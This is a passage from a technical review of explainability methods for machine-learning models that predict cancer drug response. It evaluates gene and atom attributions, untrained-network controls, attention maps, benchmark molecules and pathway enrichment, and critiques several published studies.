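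An explanation can be faithful, stable or biologically plausible without being either of the other two. Suppose a network predicts response to a leukaemia drug from a single gene that marks kidney tissue. Integrated gradients attributes the whole prediction to that gene, which is faithful. But the gene has no known connection to the drug, and a retrained network might use a different kidney marker. Another method might ignore the network and rank genes by their average expression. Its list would be stable because it would be the same every time, but it would not explain the network's predictions. A third method could draw ten genes at random from the pathway of the drug's target. Each list would look plausible, but the lists would differ from run to run and would not depend on the network.

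Plausibility is the easiest of the three to report because it requires only a literature search. Zhou and colleagues point out that agreement with human knowledge is evidence only of plausibility, since a model and a person can reach the same prediction in different ways. *Explainable AI for Cancer Drug Response Prediction* (2026), which introduces the ILLUME+ method, goes beyond plausibility by reporting robustness scores as well as the recovery of known drug targets.

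### Two genes with the same values

Models can weight genes with identical values differently and still make the same predictions, as with ERBB2 and its neighbours. The table shows three such models for a sample where x₁ = x₂ = 2 and the baseline is zero.

| Model | Prediction | Score of gene 1 | Score of gene 2 | Prediction if gene 1 alone drops to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
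| (x₁ + x₂)/2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3x₁ − 2x₂ | 2 | 6 | −4 | −4 |

All three sets of scores are faithful, although gene 2 appears to work against gene 1 in the third model. The models' predictions differ only when the two genes have different values, as in the last column.

Real genes rarely match exactly, but a model with enough genes can make the same predictions from different weights without exact matches. A linear model with a weight for each of 19,000 genes, trained on 900 cell lines, has only one condition to meet per cell line. That leaves at least 18,100 independent ways to change the weights without changing any prediction on the training lines. Many of these changes would spoil the predictions for new lines, but changes that only move weight between genes that rise and fall together would have little effect on them. A deep network has more weights than this, and for any one drug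 there are fewer than 900 useful examples because, as Lenhof and colleagues note, drug-sensitive samples are especially scarce.

The number of genes a model uses can depend almost entirely on the penalty that developers put on large weights. Bontonou, Haget and colleagues (2024), in *A Comparative Analysis of Gene Expression Profiling*, trained logistic regressions, linear models that output a probability, to distinguish breast tumours from healthy breast tissue. With a penalty on the absolute size of the weights, the model used about 200 genes. With a penalty on their squares, it used all of the roughly 14,400 genes in the data. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for each class, was 99.7% with the first penalty and 99.2% with the second.

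### Genes that are sufficient but not necessary

The team's earlier study, from 2023, measured how many of its top genes a trained model needs. Bontonou and colleagues used 9,680 tumour samples with 16,335 genes and trained a logistic regression to recognise 33 cancer types, with a balanced accuracy of 93.2%. For each correctly classified sample, they ranked the genes by integrated gradients. They then set more and more genes to their average values and recorded how far the probability of the correct type fell:

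prediction gap = max(f(original sample) − f(sample with some genes set to average), 0)

When the researchers started from the bottom of the ranking, they could set all but the top 50 or so genes to their average values before the prediction got worse. When they started from the top, they had to remove about 800 genes to make it much worse. The top 50 genes are therefore sufficient for the prediction but not necessary. Both counts are rough because the researchers derived them from the area under a curve, which gives an exact number of genes only if the prediction holds steady and then collapses at one point.

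The model also classified well when only 800 randomly chosen genes kept their values and the rest were set to average, even when the draw excluded the 800 highest-ranked genes.

In the 2024 study, Bontonou and colleagues tested a small neural network that classifies breast tissue as tumour or healthy. Its decisions stayed the same when they kept only its roughly 1,400 top-ranked genes, and also when they removed those genes. New models that they trained on only the 100 lowest-ranked genes were as accurate as any. This task is unusually easy because about 90% of the genes differ significantly between tumour and healthy tissue.

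Gene lists can also be interchangeable when predicting treatment response, which is much harder. *Transcriptome-informed multi-modal AI for predicting neoadjuvant therapy response from breast cancer biopsies* (2026) predicts whether drug treatment before surgery will eliminate a breast tumour, using gene expression that a model inferred from images of stained tissue. With 1,000 random genes, the area under the ROC curve was always between 0.679 and 0.699, where guessing gives 0.5. Random lists of ten genes were less reliable, and the worst of 25 lists reached only 0.594. Deliberately chosen lists, including published clinical signatures, did not consistently outperform random ones. These genes are probably more interchangeable than genes with measured expression would be, because all the expression values came from the same images. However, Parca and colleagues used measured expression in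 cell lines and found that random gene sets predicted drug response about as well as the genes around a drug's target.

### What removing a gene can show

Redundancy also makes removal tests easy to misread. Zhou and colleagues describe a model that uses only x₁. If researchers delete x₁ and retrain, the new model may be just as accurate using x₂ instead, and they would wrongly conclude that x₁ had not mattered to the first model. Retraining shows whether the data contain a substitute. To find out which genes an existing model uses, researchers have to keep its weights fixed. They should also remove genes in groups, because a model that needs only one of two genes will predict just as well without the other.

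A more direct test of faithfulness is to alter the data so that the correct explanation is known. Zhou and colleagues gave photographs of birds random labels, then altered every photograph that had one particular label, for example by adding a watermark. A network that labelled nearly all the photographs correctly had to be using the alteration. SHAP did best of the five attribution methods they tested, but it assigned only 69% of its attribution to the altered area, which on average covered 40% of the picture. The rest went to parts that carried no information about the label.

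Some benchmarks for molecules define in advance which atoms determine the label, so the correct explanation is known. A similar test for drug response could shuffle the measured responses among cell lines, then raise the value of one chosen gene in every line labelled sensitive after the shuffle. An attribution method that failed to rank that gene first would deserve little trust on real data.

### Plausible genes from an untrained network

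A network with random weights has learned nothing, so its attributions should not look biologically meaningful. Grundy (2026) tested this in *Prediction-to-Pathway Tracing*, which explains a classifier that distinguishes 33 tumour types from 60,660 gene features with 93.1% accuracy.

Gradient times input ranked familiar tissue markers highly, including KLK3, the gene for prostate-specific antigen, and ALB, the gene for albumin, which the liver releases into the blood. Grundy then compared the top genes with published perturbation signatures, lists of genes whose expression changes when researchers disturb cells in a particular way. The top genes had 54 statistically significant associations with these signatures, compared with an average of 14.9 for random sets of genes with similar expression levels.

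Grundy also repeated the analysis with untrained networks and with a simple ranking of genes by their average expression. Both gave significant associations, more than the random sets did, and these matched the right tissues. This is probably because gradient times input multiplies the gradient by the gene's value. Liver tumours contain so much albumin RNA that ALB can score highly with almost any gradient. An untrained network can therefore produce a plausible gene list even though it has learned nothing from the data.

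Grundy got a clearer result by replacing the ten highest-ranked genes for each tumour type and measuring how far the classifier's margin fell. The margin is the correct type's lead over the alternatives, measured here in logits, the classifier's raw scores.

| Source of the ranking | Fall in the margin (logits) |
|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 29.3 |
| Gradient times input | 28.6 |
| Attributions of an untrained network | 19.9 |
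| Average expression | 17.1 |
| Gradient alone (saliency) | Less than 1 |
| Random genes with matching expression | Less than 1 |

The trained classifier's rankings had the largest effect, so they do contain information about what it learned. But the untrained network's ranking had about 70% as much effect. If Grundy had compared the top genes only with random ones, the gap between 29 and less than 1 would have made the explanations look far more specific to the trained classifier than they are. The gradient alone also gave no significant associations with the signatures. It may give high ranks to genes that are almost silent in the sample, and replacing those would change little.

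The top genes were not very stable. Grundy measured the overlap between marker sets with the Jaccard index, the number of genes in both sets divided by the number in at least one. The mean was 0.23 for networks that differed only in their random starting weights and 0.20 across different model configurations. At either value, two lists of ten genes would share three or four.

Grundy concludes that the signatures mostly reflect tissue identity rather than cancer-specific processes. That is fine for a tumour type classifier, but tissue identity often confounds drug response models. Developers still need to apply the full set of controls to drug response, where the signal is weaker and ChemProbe's raw scores, for example, looked much like those from an untrained network.

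Even an explanation that truly matches known biology may not help predict the results of experiments. Kendiukhov (2026) examined scGPT and Geneformer, two large models of gene expression in single cells, and found that their attention patterns reflected known protein interactions and gene regulation. But simple properties of individual genes predicted the effects of perturbations better than attention did, with areas under the ROC curve of 0.81 to 0.88, compared with 0.70 for attention.

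### Spreading and averaging the scores

If correlation between genes distorts their importance scores, one remedy is to spread the scores across correlated genes. Real data can't show whether this makes the scores more accurate, so Bontonou and colleagues simulated tumours for which they knew the right genes. Each of 33 simulated cancer types had 37 overactive pathways, containing about 370 of the 15,000 genes. A logistic regression classified 99.5% of the samples correctly, but only 72% of a sample's 370 top-scoring genes belonged to the overactive pathways. In a second, more realistic simulation, where cancer types could share pathways, accuracy was 99.9% but the overlap was only 43%, compared with about 2.5% expected by chance. Integrated gradients may still have scored the genes correctly for this model, because a model can classify almost perfectly using only some of the genes in the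 overactive pathways.

The researchers then spread each gene's score over the genes whose expression correlated with it. The overlap rose to 100% in the first simulation and 96% in the second. This works well when whole pathways matter, as they did by design in these simulations. But for a drug that targets ERBB2, it would shift credit from ERBB2 to neighbouring genes on chromosome 17 that may have no effect on the drug. It also makes the scores less faithful, because a gene that the model doesn't use can get a high score.

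In *Uncovering expression signatures of synergistic drug response*, Janizek, Dincer and colleagues (2021) instead averaged attribution scores over many models. They first tested when attributions recover the right genes, using 240 datasets with outcomes they had generated from known genes. The inputs were independent values, values correlated in groups, or real expression profiles from people with acute myeloid leukaemia. The outcomes ranged from simple linear functions of the genes to functions with thresholds and interactions between genes.

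Researchers compared three linear methods with Shapley values from neural networks and from gradient-boosted trees, which add decision trees one at a time so that each corrects the errors of those before it. With independent inputs and linear outcomes, every method found all the right genes. When the outcomes were non-linear, Shapley values did better than the linear methods. With real leukaemia profiles, all five methods tended to do poorly, and their results varied widely.

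Janizek and colleagues trained 20 models of each type on bootstrap samples, drawn from the same data with some samples repeated and others left out. The types of model with lower prediction error generally found more of the right genes. Among models of the same type, however, error was not significantly related to the number of right genes found. If a developer retrains a network 20 times, explaining the most accurate version may therefore be no better than explaining one picked at random.

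Ensembles found more of the right genes on average than single models, and their results varied less. To see why, suppose that one gene determines the response and four others closely follow it. Each trained model relies on only one of the five, which is the right gene 40% of the time and each of the others 15% of the time. A single model's explanation is then wrong 60% of the time, but averaging over 100 models gives the right gene an importance score of about 0.40 and each of the others about 0.15. If the five genes had identical values, each would average 0.20, and training more models would not help.

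Averaging several models' Shapley values or integrated gradients gives exactly the explanation of their average prediction, as long as the models share a baseline. The averaged explanation is therefore faithful to the ensemble but can be wrong about any single model in it. Developers who publish this explanation should also use the ensemble to make the predictions.

Janizek and colleagues applied their method, EXPRESS, to leukaemia cells from 285 patients. Laboratories had treated the cells outside the body with just over 130 pairs of drugs. The models predicted synergy, which is how much more two drugs do together than their separate effects would suggest. Boosted trees were more accurate than deep networks in most comparisons, so the final ensemble consisted entirely of boosted trees. The researchers added models until the scores stopped changing, and the final ensemble had 100.

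Many of the top genes were related to how far blood cells had matured. The team then took gene lists for more and less mature cells from a separate dataset and compared the genes' expression with synergy. Many combinations with venetoclax, a drug that blocks the survival protein BCL-2, had more synergy in tumours with a more mature profile. Other researchers had shown that one kind of mature leukaemia cell tends to resist venetoclax and that ruxolitinib can overcome this resistance. EXPRESS identified the same pair of drugs, which is encouraging outside support. The comparison with the gene lists is weaker evidence because it used the same synergy measurements as the models and so did not test the pattern in new patients.

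The association between BCL2 expression and synergy for venetoclax combinations is much weaker than Janizek and colleagues make it look. They report "markedly increased" synergy with a p-value of 4 × 10⁻⁷⁰, but the correlation was only 0.156. A correlation that weak needs about 13,000 observations to give such a small p-value, so the test must have treated many measurements from the same 285 patients as independent.

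### A test protocol for drug response

Suppose a team wants to publish the 20 genes that its model relies on most for one drug. The checks below start with those that take the least work, and each supports a different claim.

1. Retrain the model at least ten times, with new starting weights and with bootstrap samples of the cell lines. The team should resample whole lines, because all the measurements on a line share one expression profile. If the same genes stay near the top, the team can claim that the list does not depend on one training run. The list could still consist of tissue markers, which may be just as stable.

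2. Randomise the model. The team calculates the same scores for untrained networks, and for networks trained on responses that it has shuffled among the cell lines within each drug. Shuffling in this way keeps each drug's average response but destroys the link to gene expression. If the original list clearly differs from both controls, the team can claim that the list reflects something the model learned from the responses.

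3. Match on expression level. The team counts how many known targets or pathway genes are in its list, then does the same for random sets of genes with similar expression. Standardising the inputs does not make this step unnecessary. A gene that is active in only 1% of cell lines, at the same level in each, has a standardised value of about 10 in those lines, so it can receive large scores there. The random genes should therefore also vary across the lines in a similar way. A higher count than in the matched sets supports the claim that the list agrees with known biology more than such genes would by chance.

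4. Remove the genes from the input without retraining, first singly and then together with the genes that correlate with them. The controls are matched random genes and the top genes from the untrained networks. *Panoramic modelling of single-cell transcriptomes at scale with CellNet* (2026) has a strict version of such matching, which accepts a control only if the total expression removed and the number of active genes are within 10% of the original. If removing the listed genes changes the predictions more than the controls do, the team can claim that this model depends on them, which is the claim of faithfulness. If the per-drug correlation on unseen cell lines also falls, the genes help the model to predict correctly.

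5. Perturb the gene in cells. The team switches the gene off, or reduces its expression, in several cell lines and measures the response to the drug again. It should do the same with the gene's correlated neighbours and with some low-ranked genes, to see whether a high rank predicts a larger effect. A change in response supports the claim that the gene influences the drug's effect in those cells. If the response does not change, the explanation may still be faithful, because a kidney marker can help a model predict the response without having any effect on the drug.

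## What the explanations say about drug chemistry

Attribution methods can score parts of the drug molecule as well as genes. These scores interest chemists because knowing which atoms make a drug work would let them keep those atoms and alter the rest.

### From a fingerprint to the atoms

Baptista, Correia and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating molecular representations in machine learning models for drug response prediction*, traced the scores for one compound back to its atoms. They had trained a network on about 3,500 compounds to predict which ones act on a particular tumour cell line. Its input was ECFP4, a 1,024-bit Morgan-type fingerprint. To calculate it, software starts from each atom and records the fragments that reach zero, one and two bonds away. A fixed formula (a hash) assigns each fragment to one of the 1,024 bits, and the software sets that bit to 1.

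The compound is a close relative of colchicine, which binds to tubulin, a protein needed for cell division. The network correctly predicted that the compound was active. Baptista and colleagues used Deep SHAP to distribute the difference between this prediction and a base value of 0.46 among the bits. They then looked up the fragments represented by the ten highest-scoring bits and described nine of them.

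| Bit | Part of the molecule |
|---|---|
| 900 | Trimethoxyphenyl ring (a carbon ring with three methoxy groups) |
| 576, 706 | Methoxy groups on that ring |
| 813, 724, 334 | Carbon atoms in the same ring |
| 907 | Keto group that can form a hydrogen bond with tubulin |
| 947 | Carbon atom attached to a methoxy group |
| 302 | Apparently part of the central seven-membered ring |

Chemists already considered the trimethoxyphenyl ring essential for binding tubulin, so the scores are plausible. But six of the nine bits describe that ring, and the network could divide the ring's weight among them in many ways, as with ERBB2 and its neighbours. The ring's total score is therefore more reliable than any single bit's score. If the training data contained other relatives of colchicine, the network may also have learned to recognise the whole family. The scores would then highlight much the same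 atoms, whether or not those atoms touch tubulin.

Fingerprints also lose information because unrelated fragments sometimes share a bit, and the bit's score then covers both. The absence of a fragment can also influence the prediction, but a drawing of the molecule can't show that influence because the missing fragment has no atoms to mark.

When a model reads the drug as a SMILES string, the explanation gives a score to each symbol in the string. Some symbols are atoms, but others are brackets or digits that mark where a ring closes, and these have no obvious place in a drawing of the molecule. Symbols that are close together in the string may also be far apart in the molecule, and vice versa. For example, benzene is written c1ccccc1, and its first and last carbon atoms are bonded to each other.

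Molecular graphs avoid this problem because the scores apply directly to atoms and bonds. Wang, Kumar and Rajapakse's XGDP, a graph-based drug response model, uses GNNExplainer to highlight functional groups, the groups of atoms that give a molecule its characteristic chemistry. *Explainable AI for Network Pharmacology* criticises GNNExplainer because its objective does not favour biologically plausible results. This is an advantage for judging faithfulness, since a method biased towards familiar groups would tend to find them even in a model that ignored them.

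### PaccMann's attention maps

PaccMann, from IBM Research, was an early attempt to explain both halves of the input, the cell line's genes and the drug's structure. Oskooei, Born and colleagues (2018), in *PaccMann*, reported that attention let them identify the genes, bonds and atoms that the network used. Manica, Oskooei and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Explainable Anticancer Compound Sensitivity Prediction via Multimodal Attention-based Convolutional Encoders*, developed the model further with GDSC data on 208 drugs and 985 cell lines. They represented each drug as 32 equivalent SMILES strings to give the network more examples.

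PaccMann calculates an attention weight αᵢ for each symbol in the string:

uᵢ = Vᵀ tanh(Wₑsᵢ + W_g G)

αᵢ = exp(uᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ)

Here sᵢ describes the symbol, G is the tumour's gene expression, and V, Wₑ and W_g are learned weights. Because G appears in the formula, the same atom can receive different weights in two tumours, which an explanation of who responds would need. However, G adds the same amount inside the tanh for every symbol. If tanh were a straight line, this amount would cancel in the second formula, so any influence the tumour has on the weights comes from the curvature of tanh. Comparing the attention maps for one drug across several cell lines would show how large that influence is.

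Manica, Oskooei and Born's main example, in *ERCIM News*, compares the maps for two very similar drugs, imatinib and masitinib, in one chronic myeloid leukaemia cell line. The weights differed mainly around the ring where the molecules differ, and the researchers concluded that this ring matters for how the drugs work. (They describe the change as a thiazole replaced by a piperazine, but both drugs contain a piperazine, and the ring that differs is a pyrimidine in imatinib.) But that ring is the only place where the two inputs differ, so almost any network's weights would change most around it.

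They also found that drugs with similar structures had similar attention patterns, with a correlation of 0.64, and took this as evidence that the model had learned about chemical structure. An untrained network would probably show some correlation too, because similar inputs tend to produce similar outputs.

PaccMann's gene weights can't explain why one drug would suit a tumour better than another. The layer that calculates them receives only the expression profile, so a cell line has the same gene weights for imatinib, masitinib and every other drug. Manica and colleagues had also narrowed the input to 2,128 genes by starting from each drug's known targets and following a map of protein interactions. The most heavily weighted genes included many involved in programmed cell death, but this is only informative if such genes are more common among them than among the rest of the 2,128.

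The model's published R² was 0.86. The 2019 paper describes a test that withholds both the drugs and the cell lines, while the *ERCIM News* article presents this figure as the result for unseen drug and cell line pairs. The article's description is much more likely to be right, because the models in DrEval had an R² close to zero on new drugs. On unseen pairs, average effects alone would account for most of that R².

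### A ranking model for breast cancer

In *Shedding light on neural learning to rank models for anticancer drug prioritization*, Sarmeili, Ghahremani-Nezhad and colleagues (2026) trained networks to rank drugs for each cell line instead of predicting each response separately. They explained the rankings with RankingSHAP, which masks some inputs, reruns the model's ranking, and measures how well the two rankings agree.

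To trace fingerprint bits back to atoms, the researchers kept only the bits whose scores were at least four standard deviations above the mean, then counted how often each atom appeared in them. They did this for both Morgan fingerprints and AtomPair fingerprints, which record pairs of atoms and the distance between them. Baptista and colleagues had considered hashed AtomPair bits impossible to trace.

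The models ranked docetaxel, a standard breast cancer drug, among the top five for several breast cancer cell lines. The highlighted atoms included those in its side chain and in a ring that it shares with related drugs, both of which chemists consider important for its activity. Two hydroxyl groups that matter less received low scores. For triptolide, an experimental drug, the method highlighted three epoxide groups and a lactone ring, which also agrees with earlier chemistry research.

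Part of this agreement could come from how the fragments are counted. A hydroxyl group's oxygen is at the edge of the molecule, typically within two bonds of only three or four other atoms, so few Morgan fragments contain it. A carbon atom where rings meet can be within two bonds of ten or more. Unless the researchers' normalisation corrects for this, central atoms will tend to score higher whatever the model has learned. The important parts of docetaxel also make up much of the molecule, so a random selection of atoms would often fall within them. A comparison with random bits would show how much of the agreement is due to the model.

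The scores may also be unstable. The researchers replaced masked features with values from background samples, but memory limits restricted them to two samples for drugs and four for genes. Other samples could give noticeably different scores.

Sarmeili and colleagues' attention layer covers only genes, and its results differed from those of RankingSHAP. In breast cancer cell lines with oestrogen receptors, RankingSHAP's top genes included many from oestrogen response pathways, which the attention weights did not emphasise. The genes with high attention overlapped more with each line's mutated genes (about 36%, against 13% for RankingSHAP). Sarmeili and colleagues regard the methods as complementary, but the attention layer belongs to a separately trained model, so some of the disagreement may come from differences between the models rather than the methods.

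### Molecules with a known answer

Comparing the atoms an explanation highlights with established chemistry tests whether the explanation is plausible. *Quantitative Evaluation of Explainable Graph Neural Networks for Molecular Property Prediction* (Rao, Zheng and Yang, 2021) points out that the explanations treated as correct in this field mostly rest on human judgement. To avoid this, *B-XAIC Dataset* (Proszewska, Danel and Rymarczyk, 2025) uses labels that follow from explicit rules. It contains 50,000 real molecules and seven yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a molecule contains boron, an indole (a particular pair of fused rings) or more than four rings. The atoms responsible for each positive answer are therefore known.

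The best graph network solved most of the tasks almost perfectly. To check that it used the right atoms, the researchers replaced those atoms with carbon. On the indole task, the network's F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, fell from 99% to 9%. So when an explanation fails to highlight the right atoms, the error comes mostly from the explanation method.

The table gives average results for several methods. The middle column is the probability that a randomly chosen atom from the pattern scores higher than one from the rest of the molecule, so guessing gives 0.5. The last column is the share of molecules without the pattern in which no atom stood out.

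| Method | Right atoms score higher | No false highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.85 | 0.39 |
| Gradient times input | 0.83 | 0.54 |
| Sampled Shapley values | 0.83 | 0.48 |
| SubgraphX | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.67 | 0.68 |

Integrated gradients found the pattern fairly well when it was present, but also highlighted something in about 60% of the molecules without it. This isn't always an error, because completeness doesn't require every atom to have an equal share, but someone looking at the picture would still think the highlighted group was important. SubgraphX, which uses Shapley values to search for influential parts of a molecule, did this much less often. GNNExplainer was the weakest of these five at finding the right atoms, which is a reason for caution about the functional groups it highlights in drug response models.

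Predicting drug response is harder than these tasks. The B-XAIC network was trained on about 40,000 molecules, whereas a drug screen may contain only a few hundred. For the tasks with larger structures, networks that predicted better also tended to have better explanations, with correlations from 0.50 to 0.93. A model that predicts poorly for new molecules is therefore likely to have poor atom scores too.

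Graph networks may be particularly hard to explain. In *Explaining compound activity predictions with a substructure-aware loss for graph neural networks*, Amara, Rodríguez-Pérez and Jiménez-Luna (2023) developed a new way of training them because existing attribution methods performed poorly. They note that a simpler method, masking one atom at a time and seeing how a random forest's prediction changes, had worked better.

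### Potency and who responds

Even a perfectly faithful atom score may not help to choose patients. If a fragment's score comes from a(drug), the drug's average effect, it explains why the drug is potent but not which of two tumours will respond better to it.

Consider an invented model in which d is 1 if the drug contains a certain fragment and 0 if it doesn't, and x is the expression of one gene:

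ln IC50 = 3 − 2d − d·x

In tumour 1, x is 1, and in tumour 2 it is −1. With the same drug minus the fragment as the baseline, the fragment scores −3 in tumour 1 and −1 in tumour 2, so a picture of the molecule would highlight the fragment for both patients. The average score, −2, is the fragment's effect on potency, and only the difference between the scores bears on which patient responds. If tumour 2 is instead the baseline for tumour 1, with the same drug in both, the fragment's input doesn't change, so integrated gradients and Shapley values give the fragment a score of exactly zero and attribute the whole difference in prediction to the gene.

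The size of such differences in real models depends on whether they use chemistry to rank tumours. Heo tested this on 233 drugs and 687 cell lines from GDSC2, withholding drugs from training. Without any drug information, a ridge regression (a linear model that penalises large weights) had an average per-drug correlation of 0.645. Adding Morgan fingerprints or lists of drug targets raised it to 0.646, and so did adding 2,048 random numbers. For the 104 drugs with data on how they change gene expression, adding those data also raised the correlation by only 0.001.

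These results are less decisive than they look, because the linear model makes them almost inevitable. It adds a weighted sum of drug features to a weighted sum of cell features. For any one drug, the drug sum is the same in every cell line, so it shifts all the predictions equally and can't change their order. Drug features can affect the order only through their small effect on the cell feature weights.

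Heo's transformer is a better test because it can combine drug and cell features in more complex ways. Fingerprints raised its per-drug correlation by 0.008, and neither target lists nor the gene expression data improved it significantly. In three other datasets, fingerprints raised the correlation by between 0.001 and 0.017. In models like these, atom scores can reflect little except a drug's potency.

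If the model has trained on a drug, however, the drug's fingerprint can act as a label. The network can learn which cell lines respond to erlotinib and recognise the drug by any distinctive fragment. That fragment's score could then differ between tumours even though the fragment plays no part in how the drug works.

### Grouping drugs by mechanism

Heo also used each drug's mechanism class in two ways. Adding it as an input to the ridge regression left the per-drug correlation unchanged, which again follows from the model's design. But giving drugs of the same class 20 times as much weight in training raised the correlation from 0.425 to 0.655 for EGFR inhibitors and from 0.427 to 0.673 for ERK MAPK inhibitors, which act on the growth-signal chain containing BRAF and MEK. Training only on drugs of the same class raised it further.

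| Class | Drugs | Trained on all drugs | Trained on the same class | Expected from averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EGFR | 7 | 0.425 | 0.799 | 0.81 |
| ERK MAPK | 11 | 0.427 | 0.723 | 0.72 |
| PI3K/mTOR | 23 | 0.610 | 0.702 | 0.68 |
| Other receptor kinases | 12 | 0.605 | 0.640 | 0.64 |
| Programmed cell death | 13 | 0.524 | 0.515 | 0.53 |
| DNA repair and stability | 13 | 0.742 | 0.730 | 0.73 |

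Heo concludes that the limit lies in the mixture of training drugs and not in how models encode them. Within a class, the model also did better than copying the responses to a single related drug, which Heo takes as a sign that it learned something more general. The last column suggests a simpler explanation. If the responses to any two drugs in a class correlate at r, the response to one drug should correlate with the average response to m others at

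r√m / √(1 + (m − 1)r)

For EGFR inhibitors, Heo reports an average r of 0.697, and with six other drugs the formula gives 0.81. The formula assumes that all pairs in the class are equally similar, but it comes close to the actual result in every row. The model may therefore have done little more than average the same cell lines' responses to related drugs, and a new patient's tumour has no such responses on record.

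Heo's other strategy is to test the new drug on some cell lines, find known drugs with a similar pattern of responses, and use them to predict how the remaining lines will respond. Testing 50 lines raised the per-drug correlation from 0.645 to 0.701, so these measurements were more informative about which lines respond than the drug's structure was. With ten lines or fewer, the strategy hardly helped.

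Heo acknowledges that both strategies have limits. Training within a class requires drugs that share a mechanism and depend strongly on one pathway. Matching requires similar drugs in the reference data, and failed on PRISM, where many drugs had no counterpart in GDSC2. All the main results come from IC50 values in cell lines, so only a study in patients could show whether either strategy improves treatment.

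### A model that relies mostly on the drugs

*A dual granular balanced deep forest model for effective drug combination prediction* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that depends heavily on its drug inputs. The model, made of layers of decision trees, uses 166 structural features of each drug and the expression of 890 genes to predict whether two drugs have a synergistic effect on a cell line. The drug features accounted for about 90% of the total SHAP attribution and the genes for about 11% (the published shares add up to slightly more than 100%).

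The data contain only 61 drugs, and the researchers split the data by sample, so the test drugs also occurred in training. The model could therefore use the structural features to identify drugs that often work well in combination. One of the most influential features records an oxygen atom close to a CH₂ group, which is common in drugs. Gong and colleagues suggest that it might affect how a drug enters cells or binds its target, but it could equally help the model to tell the 61 drugs apart.

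When a drug feature and a gene act together, Shapley values divide the credit between them. Part of the drugs' 90% share may therefore depend on the cell line, so the figure doesn't directly measure average drug effects. Gong and colleagues found one such pattern, in which the oxygen feature mattered most at intermediate expression of the gene MAP3K4. They could find out how much of the drugs' share varies in this way by comparing each drug pair's scores across cell lines.

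### Testing a chemical explanation in the laboratory

Chemists can test an atom score with a matched pair, two compounds that differ in only one group. They should first predict how much the change will weaken the drug. They should also change a low-scoring group of similar size, because almost any alteration might reduce a drug's activity. To test a claim about who responds, they need to measure both compounds in several cell lines and check whether the difference in activity varies as the model predicts. Imatinib and masitinib form such a pair, but in their *ERCIM News* account Manica and colleagues don't compare the shift in attention with the drugs' measured IC50 values.

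*A novel explainable AI for revealing determinants of cancer drug response* (2026) uses SHAP scores for genes and drug structure to explain its model's predictions. The developers tested the drug pictilisib on six cell lines, and five of the six predictions (83.3%) were correct. They take this as support for the explanations as well, but tests on a single drug can't show whether the model scored the parts of the molecule correctly.

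Predicting new compounds is a more demanding test. The review *Artificial intelligence for antimicrobial resistance* describes how Wong and colleagues extracted the substructures behind a graph network's predictions of antibiotic activity. These led them to a new structural class of antibiotics that worked against resistant bacteria in infected mice. This success doesn't by itself show how the molecules kill bacteria.

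If changing a highlighted chemical group made a cancer drug lose activity, the mechanism would still be uncertain. The altered molecule might no longer bind its target, but it might also dissolve poorly, fail to enter the cell or break down sooner. Researchers would have to measure binding to the target and the drug's concentration inside the cells to tell these possibilities apart.

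## From single genes to pathways and gene networks

Genes work in groups, so researchers often want to know which cellular process a prediction depends on as well as which genes. Explanations based on groups can also be more stable than those based on single genes. If a model relies on ten genes from one pathway, retraining may change how the genes rank in importance while their total importance stays much the same.

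Researchers can link genes to biological processes in three ways. They can score the genes as usual and then check whether the highest-scoring ones include unusually many members of a known pathway, which biologists call enrichment. They can search a trained model for genes that it uses together, without consulting a list of known pathways. Or they can build the pathways into a neural network before training, so that each pathway has its own units.

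### Enrichment of a ranked gene list

Suppose a model ranks ten genes by importance, and a pathway contains the genes ranked first and third. To calculate the enrichment score, one goes down the list, adding 1/2 to a running sum for each pathway gene and subtracting 1/8 for each of the other eight.

| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the pathway | yes | no | yes | no | no | no | no | no | no | no |
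| Running sum | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.875 | 0.75 | 0.625 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0 |

The score is the running sum's greatest distance from zero, here 0.875. In general, for a pathway S,

ES = max over ℓ of | share of S in the top ℓ genes − share of all other genes in the top ℓ |

The probability of scoring at least 0.875 out of 1 by chance is 13%, because six of the 45 ways to place two genes among ten score that high. Three of those six put both genes in the bottom three ranks, and they score high because the formula ignores the sign of the sum. Ignoring the sign makes sense if the list runs from genes that favour sensitivity to genes that favour resistance. If the list runs from important to unimportant genes, a high score can mean that the model hardly uses the pathway.

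With thousands of genes, researchers usually shuffle the gene names to estimate what would appear by chance. This treats the genes as independent, but genes in the same pathway often vary together, so a model that gives weight to one tends to rank the others nearby. Shuffling the names breaks up these groups and makes the real list look more unusual than it is. Retraining the model on shuffled drug responses keeps the groups intact. Grundy found enrichment in untrained networks, which shows why such a control matters.

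Enrichment also can't reveal a process that nobody has described, because it only compares the list with existing pathways.

### How ILLUME+ explains a prediction

*Explainable AI for Cancer Drug Response Prediction* introduces ILLUME+, a method that searches for groups of genes without using known pathways. Ciaperoni and colleagues used CCLE expression profiles and GDSC responses to train a separate model for each drug.

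The first step was to replace the IC50 values with three classes. For each drug, the third of the training cell lines with the lowest values was labelled "sensitive", the next third "intermediate" and the rest "resistant". This discards information, since two lines on either side of a cut-off may have nearly identical IC50 values, but it allows explanations in the form of simple rules.

They then used an algorithm called Boruta to reduce the 18,174 genes to between 776 and 2,774 per drug. Boruta adds a shuffled copy of every gene to the data, trains a random forest, and keeps the real genes that are repeatedly more important than most of the shuffled ones. The researchers ran it only on the training cell lines, which avoids the leakage that has affected many other models.

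The model they explained uses gradient-boosted trees rather than a deep network. It predicts the three classes with an average F1 score of 0.47, compared with about 0.33 for guessing. Scores for single drugs range from 0.35 to 0.58, so some of the explanations describe models that have learned almost nothing about drug response.

ILLUME+ approximates this model with a simpler one. A small network produces a table of weights W for each cell line, which converts its expression profile x into 96 numbers:

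z = W(x)·x

During training, the method tries to keep cell lines close together in z if they have similar expression and receive similar predictions. A logistic regression then predicts the class from z. If β₁ to β₉₆ are its coefficients, the importance of gene i is

ψᵢ = β₁W₁ᵢ(x) + β₂W₂ᵢ(x) + … + β₉₆W₉₆ᵢ(x)

An earlier version, ILLUME, needed too much memory for expression data. With 500 genes, the new version reduced peak memory use from 4.5 to 1.1 gigabytes.

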